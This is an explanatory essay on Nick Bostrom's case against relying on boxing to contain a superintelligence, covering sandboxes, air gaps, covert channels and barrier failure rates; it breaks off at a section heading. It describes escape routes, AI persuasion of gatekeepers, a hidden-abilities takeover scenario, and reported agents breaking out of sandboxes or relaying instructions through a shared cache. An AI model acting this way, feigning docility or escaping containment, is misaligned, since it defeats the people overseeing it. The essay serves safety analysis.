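# Bostrom's argument that a boxed superintelligence would not stay isolated, and what it means for testing AI offline

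## Confining an AI: the basic ideas

AI boxing, also called confinement or containment, means restricting the channels through which an AI can affect or learn about the outside world. The box may be a locked room containing a computer, software that blocks certain requests, or a rule that the AI may answer only yes or no. People propose boxing as a way to get useful work from an untrusted AI and to test whether an AI is safe to release.

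The best-known argument against relying on a box for long comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. Neither would a machine that could prove theorems beyond any mathematician but could not run a business or win an argument.

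### The control problem

Bostrom argues in the chapters before the ninth that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, threatens humanity with catastrophe by default. In the ninth, "The control problem", he considers what the people running a project to build superintelligence could do to prevent that catastrophe.

Bostrom treats AI control as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty one party has in getting another to act on its behalf. John Danaher's 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer cannot check how many houses the agent really looked at, and pays a fee to someone who will never have to live in the one chosen. An AI project has two such problems. The sponsor needs the engineers to serve its interests,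 and background checks and audits help with that. The engineers in turn need the finished machine to serve their interests, which Bostrom calls the control problem.

Bostrom thinks that controlling an AI will need new techniques, and that they must be in place before it becomes superintelligent, since it may then be too powerful to correct. He also rules out the usual way of gaining confidence in a technology, which is to try it in the laboratory and release it gradually as its record improves, because a machine capable of strategic planning could behave well only until the trial ended.

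Bostrom divides the remaining options into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. For instance, the designers might build a system to value certain secret codes, hand these out at a steady rate, and destroy the stock if the system tries to seize it. Stunting means giving the AI slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. A tripwire shuts the AI down if it detects a dangerous ability or an attempt to cross a boundary. One of Bostrom's examples is a fake Ethernet port wired to an off switch.

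Under motivation selection, designers might write rules or goals directly into the system, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They might give it modest ambitions, or a procedure for working out what its makers would want after long reflection. Or they might start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human mind, and make it more intelligent.

A project can use both kinds of control. Bostrom thinks a box combines naturally with modest goals, because a system with such goals would not try to leave even if it found a way out. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide that a reading group used in December 2014, says that capability controls such as boxing, stunting and tripwires, used alone, seem mostly to stall a superintelligence without letting anyone use its full abilities safely. A less careful developer's unconstrained AI could then overtake the constrained one.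 The guide compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution. It adds that this comparison may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might do enough useful work to bring about a more stable situation.

Boxing has two parts. Physical containment limits an AI to a few controlled physical output channels, such as a screen but not robot arms. Informational containment limits what information enters or leaves the box. Bostrom's definition mentions only outgoing information, and he discusses restrictions on incoming information under stunting. Danaher uses "informational containment" for both directions, which is more convenient.

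Cutting an AI's internet connection is the first measure of informational containment that Bostrom considers, but someone still reads what the AI produces. The Alignment Forum's entry on AI boxing names two challenges: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing its keepers to let it out. A gatekeeper is a person who talks to a boxed AI or has the power to release it.

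### Air gaps, sandboxes and filtered connections

When people talk about taking an AI "offline", they often conflate three arrangements that fail in different ways. Suppose a company gives an AI system the source code of a program, such as the software that runs its website, and asks it to find security flaws.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and other systems. With an air gap in place, the AI can read the code, run the program on the same machine and attack its own copy any number of times. It cannot consult documentation that nobody copied over, download a missing component or reach the live servers that the company's customers use. Information, including the AI's findings, can still cross the gap with a person's help. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that a user copies data onto a removable device, such as a USB drive, and carries it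 to the other system.

The term "air gap" strictly refers only to physical separation, but its commercial use has also loosened. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones, though it rates the first two as less secure.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program runs. Software enforces the restrictions, and the underlying computer often still has a network connection. Under one definition in the US standards agency's glossary, NIST's *Sandbox*, an untrusted application gets only essential permissions and usually has no access to the file system or the network. Many sandboxes do allow network access, however. The operating system can create a sandbox by listing the files and resources a program may use and refusing everything else. A sandbox can also be a virtual machine, which is a software-made computer with its own operating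 system running inside the real one.

In a well-configured sandbox with the network turned off, the AI in the example should be able to reach only what it could reach behind the air gap: the code, the test copy and whatever tools the testers supplied. But only software separates the AI from the real machine, which may have a live network cable plugged in, and software has flaws. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered both kinds of sandbox as possible containers for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. They noted that people were still finding vulnerabilities in both. An AI that is good at finding flaws in programs would have the skill needed to find such vulnerabilities.

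The people who work on an air-gapped system can compromise its isolation. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may create unintended connections while trying to get past a technical problem.

A filtered connection puts the machine on the network but uses a firewall or similar program to inspect the traffic and let only some of it through. OPSWAT, a security company, contrasts such software-defined boundaries, which divide a network into segments, with an air gap, which removes connectivity altogether. The testers in the example might let the AI fetch components from a public software library and read technical documentation, and block everything else. The AI could then work much as a human security researcher does. It could also send information out, because a request to a permitted site carries whatever the AI puts into it, and a library that accepts public contributions may accept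 one from the AI. How far the AI can reach depends on which destinations the testers permit and what those destinations can reach.

A large AI model often runs outside the sandbox, on its developer's servers, and sends commands to the code and tools inside. A report that "the sandbox had no internet access" then covers only the code and tools, not the servers. To put a true air gap around such a system, testers would have to isolate the servers as well.

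### Evaluations and internet access

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. To measure ability, testers might give the system fifty programs with known flaws and count how many it finds. To measure tendencies, they might leave a forbidden file of answers within the system's reach and record whether the system opens it. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards, so a misleading result can do harm outside the laboratory.

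The main reason to give an AI internet access during testing is realism. Human security researchers look things up, download tools and search databases of known vulnerabilities. An AI that can't do these things may perform worse in tests than it will when customers use it, and underestimating a dangerous ability is a worse mistake than overestimating it. Some tasks, such as research on current events, can hardly be done offline. Testers can build imitation websites and networks, but this takes labour and the imitations may not be convincing.

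Strict confinement also makes developers' work slower and less convenient. Babcock and colleagues grade containment by this burden. "Light" measures are about as much trouble as adopting a software library, "medium" ones noticeably compromise performance or ease of development, and "heavy" ones severely hinder the work or the system's usefulness. They judged that AI research in 2016 neither needed more than light containment nor was likely to adopt it, but they expected light containment to be inadequate for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

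Some reasons to deny an AI internet access are unrelated to whether it is dangerous. If the answers are on the web, the AI can look them up, and the test measures nothing of interest. Websites change, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. Confidential test questions may leak.

Safety is another reason to confine an AI, because one that is looking for flaws may start probing other people's computers even without a hostile purpose. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI whose only objective is a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code in the game and set the score to the largest number the game's memory can hold. An AI that did the same might notice that the software around the game can register even larger numbers, break into that software too, and gain access to an ordinary server. Depending on how its owners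 had set up the server, the AI might then discover the internet and find other games of Mario with low scores.

Testing is the main way to learn how capable an AI system is and what its goals are, so testers must choose their precautions before they know which ones they need. An air gap limits the ways in and out of the system, but it doesn't protect the integrity of the test data or the hardware. Babcock and colleagues write that a container should also protect the logs from tampering, let researchers rerun a test and get the same result, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and stop parallel experiments from communicating.

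### The idea before 2014

Computer scientists studied confinement long before any AI needed it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson found this rule "quite impractical", in part because of covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody designed them to. He assumed that an accomplice outside would collect the data. Later writers on AI assumed instead that the program had goals of its own and needed no accomplice.

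In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge considered whether superhuman machines could be confined. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use the results of such machines safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within some years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom.

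Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could persuade the person at the terminal to release it, using only text. By 2002 he was staging role-played "AI-box" games to demonstrate this. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would create AI inside a simulated world and study it there before deciding whether to give it access to ours. He thought perfect isolation was impossible, because even observing the simulated world lets information out, but that an imperfect version would still be useful for the early, weaker systems.

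Much of Bostrom's vocabulary was in use before his book came out. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) already lists "capability control" and "motivational control" among its keywords. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI built only to answer questions, and Armstrong assumed it would be confined. He did not think a confined oracle was particularly safe, because its users remain open to manipulation and may come to depend on it. But he thought it was strictly safer than a general AI without such limits, and he saw room for many further precautions.

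## Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

The argument against relying on a box that Bostrom (2014) makes in *Superintelligence* runs through several chapters. Chapter 6 describes how an AI might take over the world, chapter 8 discusses testing an AI in a sandbox, chapter 9 covers boxing and chapter 10 covers oracles. Bostrom never lists the steps, but they come to this:

1. An AI with almost any final goal has instrumental reasons to get out of its box.
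2. A superintelligence exceeds its keepers at hacking, persuasion and planning.
3. A box worth having keeps some channel open.
4. Given time, the AI exploits a channel, or people open the box themselves.

He concludes that people cannot rely on isolation for long, and that they should use it to supplement work on the AI's motives.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve other goals, the way most people want money for what it buys.

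Motive, ability and an opening do not guarantee an escape. A prisoner may want to leave, be smarter than every guard and have a meal slot in the door, and still spend forty years in the cell. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4. Bostrom supports it partly with examples of how a box could fail and partly with reasons to distrust anyone who is sure it won't.

### Why an AI would want to get out

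Bostrom derives the motive from two theses in chapter 7. The orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

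Escaping its box could help an AI pursue all five of Bostrom's instrumental goals, though escape is not one of them. Suppose an AI's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and it runs on a single computer in a locked room. It could calculate more digits with more computers, and all the others are outside. People might also switch it off or change its goal, and then it would calculate fewer digits. The AI therefore has a reason to leave even if it doesn't resent its keepers or value freedom.

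Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence whose only goal concerned one small region of space would have reason to gather resources from far beyond it. It could use them to work out better ways of arranging the region and to build stronger defences around it. By the same reasoning, an AI whose only goal concerned what happened inside its box might have reason to take control of the building.

The motive also doesn't depend on bad intentions. Bostrom says in chapter 8 that many friendly AIs might also devise escape plans, especially as they gained confidence in their own judgment. An AI that wanted to promote human interests might be making a mistake if it let people shut it down, or let them build another AI that could turn out to be unfriendly.

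Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its goals concern the future. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need to become more intelligent. One that lacks easy ways of gathering resources, or that faces rivals as powerful as itself, may find expansion not worthwhile. An AI might be indifferent to its own destruction if it expected its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. An AI would therefore often, but not always, have a reason to get out, and it would still have to weigh that reason against the risk of getting caught.

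### Could an AI be content to stay?

Ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, has no goals of its own. Some people have proposed building superintelligence the same way, as a tool rather than an agent. If they succeeded, premise 1 would not apply to it.

Bostrom replies that a tool able to do the work of a general intelligence would have to find solutions its programmers had not foreseen. It would search a vast number of possibilities for one that met some formal test of success. A sufficiently powerful search might include planning how to conduct the search itself, and the plan might begin with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. The system would then behave like an agent trying to get out, although nobody had given it that goal.

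His evidence is a set of experiments in which researchers used evolutionary algorithms to design electronic circuits. Such an algorithm repeatedly varies a population of designs and keeps the ones that perform best. In one experiment, the circuit had to produce an oscillating signal without a capacitor, a component that had seemed indispensable. The winning design looked to the researchers as though it should not work. It was a crude radio receiver. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from personal computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and amplified them.

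The experiment shows that a search can use parts of its surroundings that its designers thought irrelevant. It is weaker evidence that a search would try to escape, because the algorithm had no model of the laboratory and planned nothing. Bostrom himself says that the search methods of the time were far too weak to plan a takeover of the world. His reply establishes that leaving out explicit goals does not rule out goal-directed behaviour, but not that such behaviour is likely.

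Bostrom thinks that giving an AI a modest goal, with a target instead of something to maximise, is not enough to make it content. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. After making a million, it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it would always gain a little by counting again and by building more equipment to count with. He also considers an AI that accepts the first plan it finds with a 95% chance of success. That plan might be to do everything possible to maximise the chance of success, which would easily meet the 95% threshold. He allows that there may be better ways to build an AI that settles for good enough.

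The reward codes described earlier are a more promising design. In Bostrom's numerical example, the AI values only these codes, and each gives it 99% of the satisfaction it could still obtain. Cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next code, while rebelling carries at least a 2% risk, and if a rebellion fails, the AI also loses all later codes. If the satisfaction still available is set at 1, an AI that cooperates can expect more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, from the next code alone. An AI that rebels has at most a 98% chance of getting anything, so its expected satisfaction is at most 0.98, even if success would bring it everything it wants. The AI should therefore cooperate, though the margin is narrow.

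Because the margin is so thin, the scheme depends on the AI trusting its operator. Bostrom thinks the AI would reasonably worry that the operator might change his mind, raise the standard or become incapacitated. If it put the chance of such a failure at 3%, cooperating would be worth at most 0.97, and a rebellion with a 98% chance of success could be the better choice. If a good box cut that chance to 50%, rebelling would be worth at most 0.5, and the AI would have reason to cooperate even with a very unreliable operator. So a box could deter an easily satisfied AI even if a determined one had a fair chance of breaking out.

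An AI with small ambitions might also stay in its box because it suspected that its world was a computer simulation. Suppose it wants only forty-five virtual paperclips and believes that the makers of most such simulations reward AIs that cooperate. It can get forty-five paperclips as easily in a simulation as in the real world, so it may behave as it thinks the simulators would like. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could make vastly more if its world were real, so it would act as if the world were real even if it thought that improbable.

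Finally, designers might build an oracle with the goal of answering one question and then stopping, while affecting the world as little as possible. Bostrom thinks such a goal would be easier to write down than a full account of human values, but he sees difficulties. "Affecting the world as little as possible" needs a measure, and the AI would follow the measure even where it diverged from what the designers meant. The AI might also undergo the equivalent of a scientific revolution and find that some of the concepts in its own rules are mistaken. Chemists once explained burning by a nonexistent substance called phlogiston, and a rule that mentioned it would be hard to apply today.

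Some critics think Bostrom exaggerates this motive. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 13*, doubts that an AI would gain anything by locking people out of its program. He thinks it might just as well decide to let anyone change it. But whether an AI gains from a change depends on the goals it already has. The AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would lose by letting people give it a different goal, however much better the new one was. Bostrom does describe cases in which an agent would benefit from changing its goals, for instance to convince a trading partner that it will keep a promise. These cases are exceptions, and an AI's designers would have to create them deliberately.

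Premise 1 is therefore true of a large class of possible AIs, those with open-ended goals about the future, but false of some that Bostrom himself describes. His argument can survive these exceptions, because a project that knew its AI had no reason to leave would have little use for a box. People build a box because they are unsure what the AI wants, so the argument can rely on the weaker premise that the AI may have a reason to leave. This premise supports only the conclusion that the AI may try to leave.

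### Why the keepers would be outmatched

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, since hacking, persuasion and planning would be strange exceptions to a superintelligence's general superiority.

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" in a table, using the term for outstanding skill at strategically important tasks. They are improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Two entries mention boxes. Social manipulation could let a boxed AI persuade its gatekeepers to release it, and hacking could let it exploit security holes in its confinement. An AI that lacked these two skills might first acquire them by improving itself. It would have to do so with only the hardware and data in the box, a limitation Bostrom does not dwell on here.

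Bostrom describes a takeover scenario in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can improve itself with their help. Second, it becomes better at designing AI than they are, and its intelligence rises rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and pretending to be docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks or hacks its way out during this phase. Fourth, once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly.

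Bostrom borrows one version of the third phase from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the contents of the vials that arrive. The proteins assemble into a primitive machine, which builds better machines. The AI in this story starts with internet access, and Bostrom notes that a boxed one would need extra steps. But he thinks that "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough for the secret phase.

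The scenario illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it. Bostrom assumes that the AI wants to seize power, and he warns readers not to fixate on the details. His more general point is that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human can think of. If so, blocking the routes people have listed gives little assurance about the routes nobody has listed.

Superior ability does not guarantee escape, because the keepers design the box and control the electricity. In a review cited in *Superintelligence 13*, the science writer Brian Clegg complains that Bostrom gives too little thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Bostrom (2015) answered this kind of objection in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, by asking why chimpanzees haven't switched off humanity. He said that humans can anticipate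 threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this even better.

The comparison fits an unconfined AI better than a boxed one, because chimpanzees never held humans in confinement or had a way to switch them off. But Clegg's proposal also has a weakness. A switch is useful only if someone has a reason to press it, and in Bostrom's scenario the AI avoids giving anyone a reason until it is too late.

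### Physical containment

A boxed AI can benefit people only if the box has some opening, which under physical containment is a few controlled output channels. Bostrom would also deny the AI robot arms inside the box, because it might use them to build a device that could break out.

For extra security, Bostrom would surround the machine with a Faraday cage, a metal mesh that blocks radio signals. Electric currents in a computer's circuits give off weak radio waves, so an AI with no transmitter might still be able to send signals to nearby radio receivers by running calculations that move the currents in particular patterns. Steven Dompier used this effect in 1975, when he wrote a program for the Altair 8800, an early microcomputer with an unshielded case, that played music through a transistor radio held close to the machine.

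Bostrom uses the radio waves mainly to show how easily a designer could overlook such a flaw. The mesh solves the problem once somebody points it out, but other equally subtle flaws may remain. In an endnote, he tentatively suggests that someone who has been certain N times that a system was safe, and wrong each time, should next time put the probability that it is safe no higher than 1/(N + 1). The limit is 1/2 after one mistake and 1/5 after four.

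The rule is crude because it ignores how thoroughly the designers have reworked the system since their last mistake, and it sets no limit for a designer who has not yet been wrong. Still, a team that has just fixed the fourth flaw it thought was its last should be less confident than it was before it found the first.

### Informational containment

Informational containment starts with cutting the internet connection, because an AI that can send messages may get people to act for it even if it controls no machinery. The gatekeepers, who are the programmers during development and later perhaps the owner, are still a weak point because, as Bostrom writes, "human beings are not secure systems."

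Keepers could narrow the remaining channel by letting the AI communicate only in plain text through a slow teletype, which would rule out emotive voices and hypnotic images. Bostrom expects this to help only a little, since books affect people greatly and are not even interactive. The keepers could go further by letting the AI answer only yes or no.

An AI's makers could also restrict the information it receives. They might give it only facts about peptide chemistry, hoping it would stay ignorant of everything else. Bostrom doubts that this would work on a superintelligence. The choice of facts would reveal something about the state of human science, the instruments chemists use and the kind of minds that would design such studies. Even with no data, the AI could examine its own program and the behaviour of its hardware. It might work out which methods of control its makers would probably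 try. Bostrom offers no example of such an inference, and it is uncertain how much an AI could deduce from so little. He concludes only that depriving an AI of information should not be the main safeguard.

The extreme case is an AI that nobody communicates with or observes. It would be of no use to anyone outside, apart from odd cases that Bostrom mentions in an endnote, such as a person who values what goes on inside the box for its own sake. Even just watching the AI to learn from it opens a channel to the outside, and so does measuring the computer's power consumption or examining its memory after shutdown. An AI that expected this could behave in whatever way would influence the observers. For example, it might malfunction in a way that made them more likely to switch it on again.

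This supports premise 3 well, but it does not show how much an AI could achieve through each channel. A power meter that one engineer reads once a month carries much less information than an open-ended conversation. Bostrom is right to treat both as breaches of isolation, but a breach may be too small to let an AI escape.

### How the box opens

Premise 4 covers several kinds of failure, including those in which the AI escapes by finding a flaw in the barrier or persuading someone to let it out. Bostrom's evidence that persuasion could work includes Yudkowsky's AI-box games. For flaws in the barrier, he relies mostly on the general point that designers overlook things.

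In other cases the barrier holds, and people open the box because everything seems to have gone well. In Bostrom's example in chapter 8, driverless vehicles and military robots become safer over many years as they become more intelligent, and people who predicted disaster look foolish. Large industries and many careers come to depend on further progress. Researchers then test a new, more general AI in a sandbox, and the results are excellent. In an abridged version of the passage, published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the researchers let the AI out of its sandbox and humanity goes "toward our doom". The AI had behaved well in order to be released, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped.

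An AI could also cause harm without leaving its box if people built a machine from its blueprints or followed a plan of its making that had effects they did not foresee. Bostrom shows that this could happen even with an oracle that answers only yes or no. A user could ask it to think of a more powerful AI, then ask whether the first symbol in that AI's binary code is a zero, then the second, and so on. A million answers would produce a program of about 125 kilobytes, and anyone who ran it would release an AI that the oracle had designed.

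The cases in which people open the box make premise 4 plausible even for a very good barrier. A project that has spent billions on a superintelligence will want to use it, and each use gives people another reason to widen the channel. But these cases depend on decisions that people could make differently. A project could refuse to release its AI however well the tests went, or refuse to run any code the AI had written. Bostrom expects commercial pressure and overconfidence to undermine such refusals, which is a prediction about institutions, not about the power of superintelligence.

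### Where Bostrom would use a box

Bostrom lists several advantages of physical confinement. It is easy to put in place, it works with many kinds of AI, including those whose designers gave no thought to safety, and it combines well with most other methods. It is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The main disadvantage is that it makes the AI less useful. It might also create a false sense of security, but a project can avoid this by treating confinement as "icing on the cake".

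One way to give an AI good values is to start it with simple temporary goals and replace them once it is sophisticated enough to represent better ones. Since the AI might resist the replacement, Bostrom suggests using capability controls to limit its powers until the new goals are in place. He also sees it as an advantage of oracles that all the standard boxing methods apply to them. He is much less confident about boxing a "genie", an AI that carries out commands in the physical world, because it would have tools and materials to work with.

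Bostrom says in the main text that combining several independent safeguards should, other things being equal, improve the odds. In an endnote, he advises designers to work on each safeguard as if it were the only one, because a leaky bucket inside another leaky bucket still leaks. Both points can hold because the benefit of a second safeguard depends on how independent it is of the first. If a box and a set of modest goals each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together only 1% of the time. If a single cause defeats both, such as an AI much more intelligent than its designers expected, the second safeguard may add almost nothing.

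### How strong is the conclusion?

One could conclude from these premises that a boxed superintelligence is certain to escape, that it is likely to escape eventually, or, most cautiously, that nobody could know beforehand that the box will hold.

The book mostly supports the cautious claim. Bostrom writes that the AI "may" persuade its gatekeepers and "might" hack its way out, and that disconnecting it from the internet does not ensure safety. He says in the preface that he placed each such qualifier "carefully and deliberately". Danaher, in his summary for IEET, reads the passage on physical containment the same way. He writes that Bostrom has nothing very negative to say about it but thinks it could have subtle vulnerabilities. The strongest statement comes at the start of chapter 12, where Bostrom calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Even that need not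 mean that boxes usually break, because a box is also temporary if its owners intend to open it. Bostrom goes on to say that people will have to master motivation selection unless they plan to keep superintelligence bottled up forever.

He went further in his TED talk. According to Amara's transcript, he first made the cautious claim that people should not be confident of keeping a superintelligent genie in its bottle forever. He then added, "Sooner or later, it will out", which means that escape is at least likely in time and, taken literally, that it is certain. Before this he had given familiar examples, such as software bugs, employees tricked into giving away passwords, radio waves and blueprints with hidden side effects. These are good reasons for doubt, but they do not show that every box must fail.

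Bostrom was more pessimistic about timing in an interview for Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*. In the passage that Hot Air (2015) reprinted under the same title, he says people can't expect to keep a superintelligent genie locked up "forever, or even for a short time". Just before this, he says that limiting an AI's capabilities could be useful in the initial stages of development. The two remarks are consistent if the initial stages come before the AI is superintelligent.

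"Sooner or later" would be right if the risk of escape stayed constant. A box with a 1% chance of failing each year would have about an even chance of lasting 69 years, and over many centuries it would almost certainly fail. But if its keepers halved the risk every year, the total risk would stay below 2% however long they waited. Growth in the AI's capabilities would raise the yearly risk and repairs would lower it, but Bostrom does not estimate either effect. Confining the AI only briefly does not necessarily help either. If there is a 10% chance that the box has a flaw the AI will notice in the first minute, confining it for a day is about as dangerous as confining it for a month.

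The claim that nobody could know beforehand doesn't depend on these estimates, and it is the claim that the rest of the argument supports best. Nobody can rule out an unknown flaw in a bridge either, but engineers trust bridges because they understand the loads on them and because similar bridges have stood for decades. Neither reason applies well to a superintelligence, which may look for the weak points and may behave well as part of a plan. Bostrom also thinks humanity would probably get only one chance. People tolerate a small doubt about a bridge partly because they can build a better one if it collapses. Someone who thought an escaped AI could be recaptured might accept everything Bostrom says about uncertainty and still be willing to rely on the box.

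In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, summarised in Shortform's *#2525* (2026), Bostrom suggested that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety. But he doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible under economic and competitive pressure. The summary does not mention boxing, so it gives no indication that he has changed his mind about it.

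## Can the technical barrier hold?

An AI can break out of its box by technical means only if the barrier has a flaw that the AI can reach and exploit. Bostrom supports this part of premise 4 mainly by pointing out that designers overlook things. Computer security offers more direct evidence, because people have been attacking and repairing such barriers for decades.

### The record of software barriers

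Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws for entries on common sandboxes and virtual machines. People had found critical flaws in every major product they looked at within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They thought it was probably feasible to fix every flaw a human could find, but saw no reason to think the repaired products would hold against something more intelligent.

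An AI is a program too, so the flaw may be in its own code. In a 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues described an AI in which one component passes numbers to another that mishandles very large ones. Such an AI might be able to run code of its choosing just by thinking about the right number. Programs can also cause some hardware failures. Researchers have corrupted a computer's memory this way from within JavaScript, the restricted language in which websites run code on visitors' machines.

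AI systems well short of superintelligence can now find and use such flaws. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern AI agent with hacking skills. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself.) In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes agents at OpenAI that got onto the open internet through previously unknown flaws in the one program that connected them to the network.

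Trail of Bits blames the large attack surface, meaning the many features that an attacker can probe. Even giving the virtual machine a display adds to it. A barrier with few features should therefore be harder to escape. A computer that accepts one file and prints one line of text has far fewer places for an AI to look for a mistake than a virtual machine with a display, a network card and a graphics processor. The past flaws in large commercial products are good evidence that such products will have more, but much weaker evidence about a small barrier built to contain an AI.

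### Covert channels

An AI may not need to break anything if information can leave by a path nobody thought to guard. Lampson described covert channels in 1973, using examples from computers that ran several people's programs. One program could repeatedly lock and unlock a file while another checked its state, reading "locked" as 1 and "unlocked" as 0. A program could also alternate between heavy and light disk use, making other programs run slower and then faster. Even the bill for using a program could carry a message, since the program's owner received a copy.

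A slow channel may be enough to break the isolation. At one bit per second, a program could send about 10,800 characters a day, or four or five pages of text.

Lampson's remedy was to control everything about the program that outsiders could observe. For instance, the operating system could make the program appear to use the disk at a constant rate, whatever it was doing. This slows the program down and blocks only the channels that the designers have thought of.

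Covert channels can also run between separate machines, and security researchers have repeatedly used them to get information out of computers with no network connection. In these demonstrations, the researchers usually control both the software on the isolated machine and a nearby receiver. A boxed AI would already be on the machine, but it would still need someone or something outside to notice the signal and act on it.

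The receiver could be another AI. Willison (2026) quotes Green's description of agents in separate sandboxes that found they could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software components. The instructions changed what the recipients did. The cache was meant to supply software, not carry messages, so this was a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Green adds that personal AI assistants share email and documents in much the same way, so hostile instructions could spread from one assistant to the next. Sandboxing each assistant would not prevent this if the assistants' work included reading shared messages.

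Information can also come in by an unplanned path. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, a 2002 paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes the evolved circuit that Bostrom cites, which turned out to be a radio receiver. Bird and Layzell used a board of transistors joined by electronic switches, and an evolutionary algorithm chose which switches to close. The algorithm scored each design on its output, regardless of where the signal came from. Nobody had fitted an aerial, so a list of inputs based on the wiring diagram would have left out radio.

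The experiment is a good reason to distrust any list of a box's channels, though the circuit only amplified the signal. To learn about the outside world from stray signals, an AI would have to work out what they meant, and many mean nothing.

### How often the barrier must hold

Suppose a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time someone runs an AI behind it. The chance that it holds through 10,000 runs is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

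AI companies carry out far more runs than that. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs when it checked its logs for incidents in July 2026, according to a company report that Willison quotes. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that many runs would produce about 14 failures on average. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the barrier would have to fail less than once in about 14 million runs.

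A company could hardly establish such a rate by trial. As a rule of thumb, being 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in N takes about 3N trials without a failure, which here means 42 million. The trials would also need an AI as capable as the one the barrier is meant to hold.

This calculation assumes that each run is independent of the others. If 1 in 10,000 is instead the chance that the box has a flaw the AI would exploit on every run, the risk over 10,000 runs is still 1 in 10,000. Real boxes fall between these two cases, because the same flaws are present on every run but the AI does not always find them.

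Whether a given failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Developers can reduce both. If they keep passwords out of the sandbox, for instance, an AI inside has none to steal. Willison describes sandboxes that hold only a placeholder for each password, with a program outside that swaps in the real one when the AI contacts an approved site. Fourteen failures might then be only a nuisance. If one failure could release a superintelligence that nobody could recapture, developers would have to justify even a rate of 1 in 14 million.

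The obvious way to improve the odds is to add a second barrier. If each barrier fails 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But suppose they also share a flaw, such as a fault in the type of processor both run on, that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating both at once. The total chance that both fail is then 1 − (0.999 × 0.9999), or about 1 in 900.

The shared flaw now accounts for most of the risk. If the developers made each barrier ten times as reliable but left the shared flaw alone, the total risk would fall only to about 1 in 1,000. They would do better to look for what the two barriers have in common.

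### An opponent that chooses where to push

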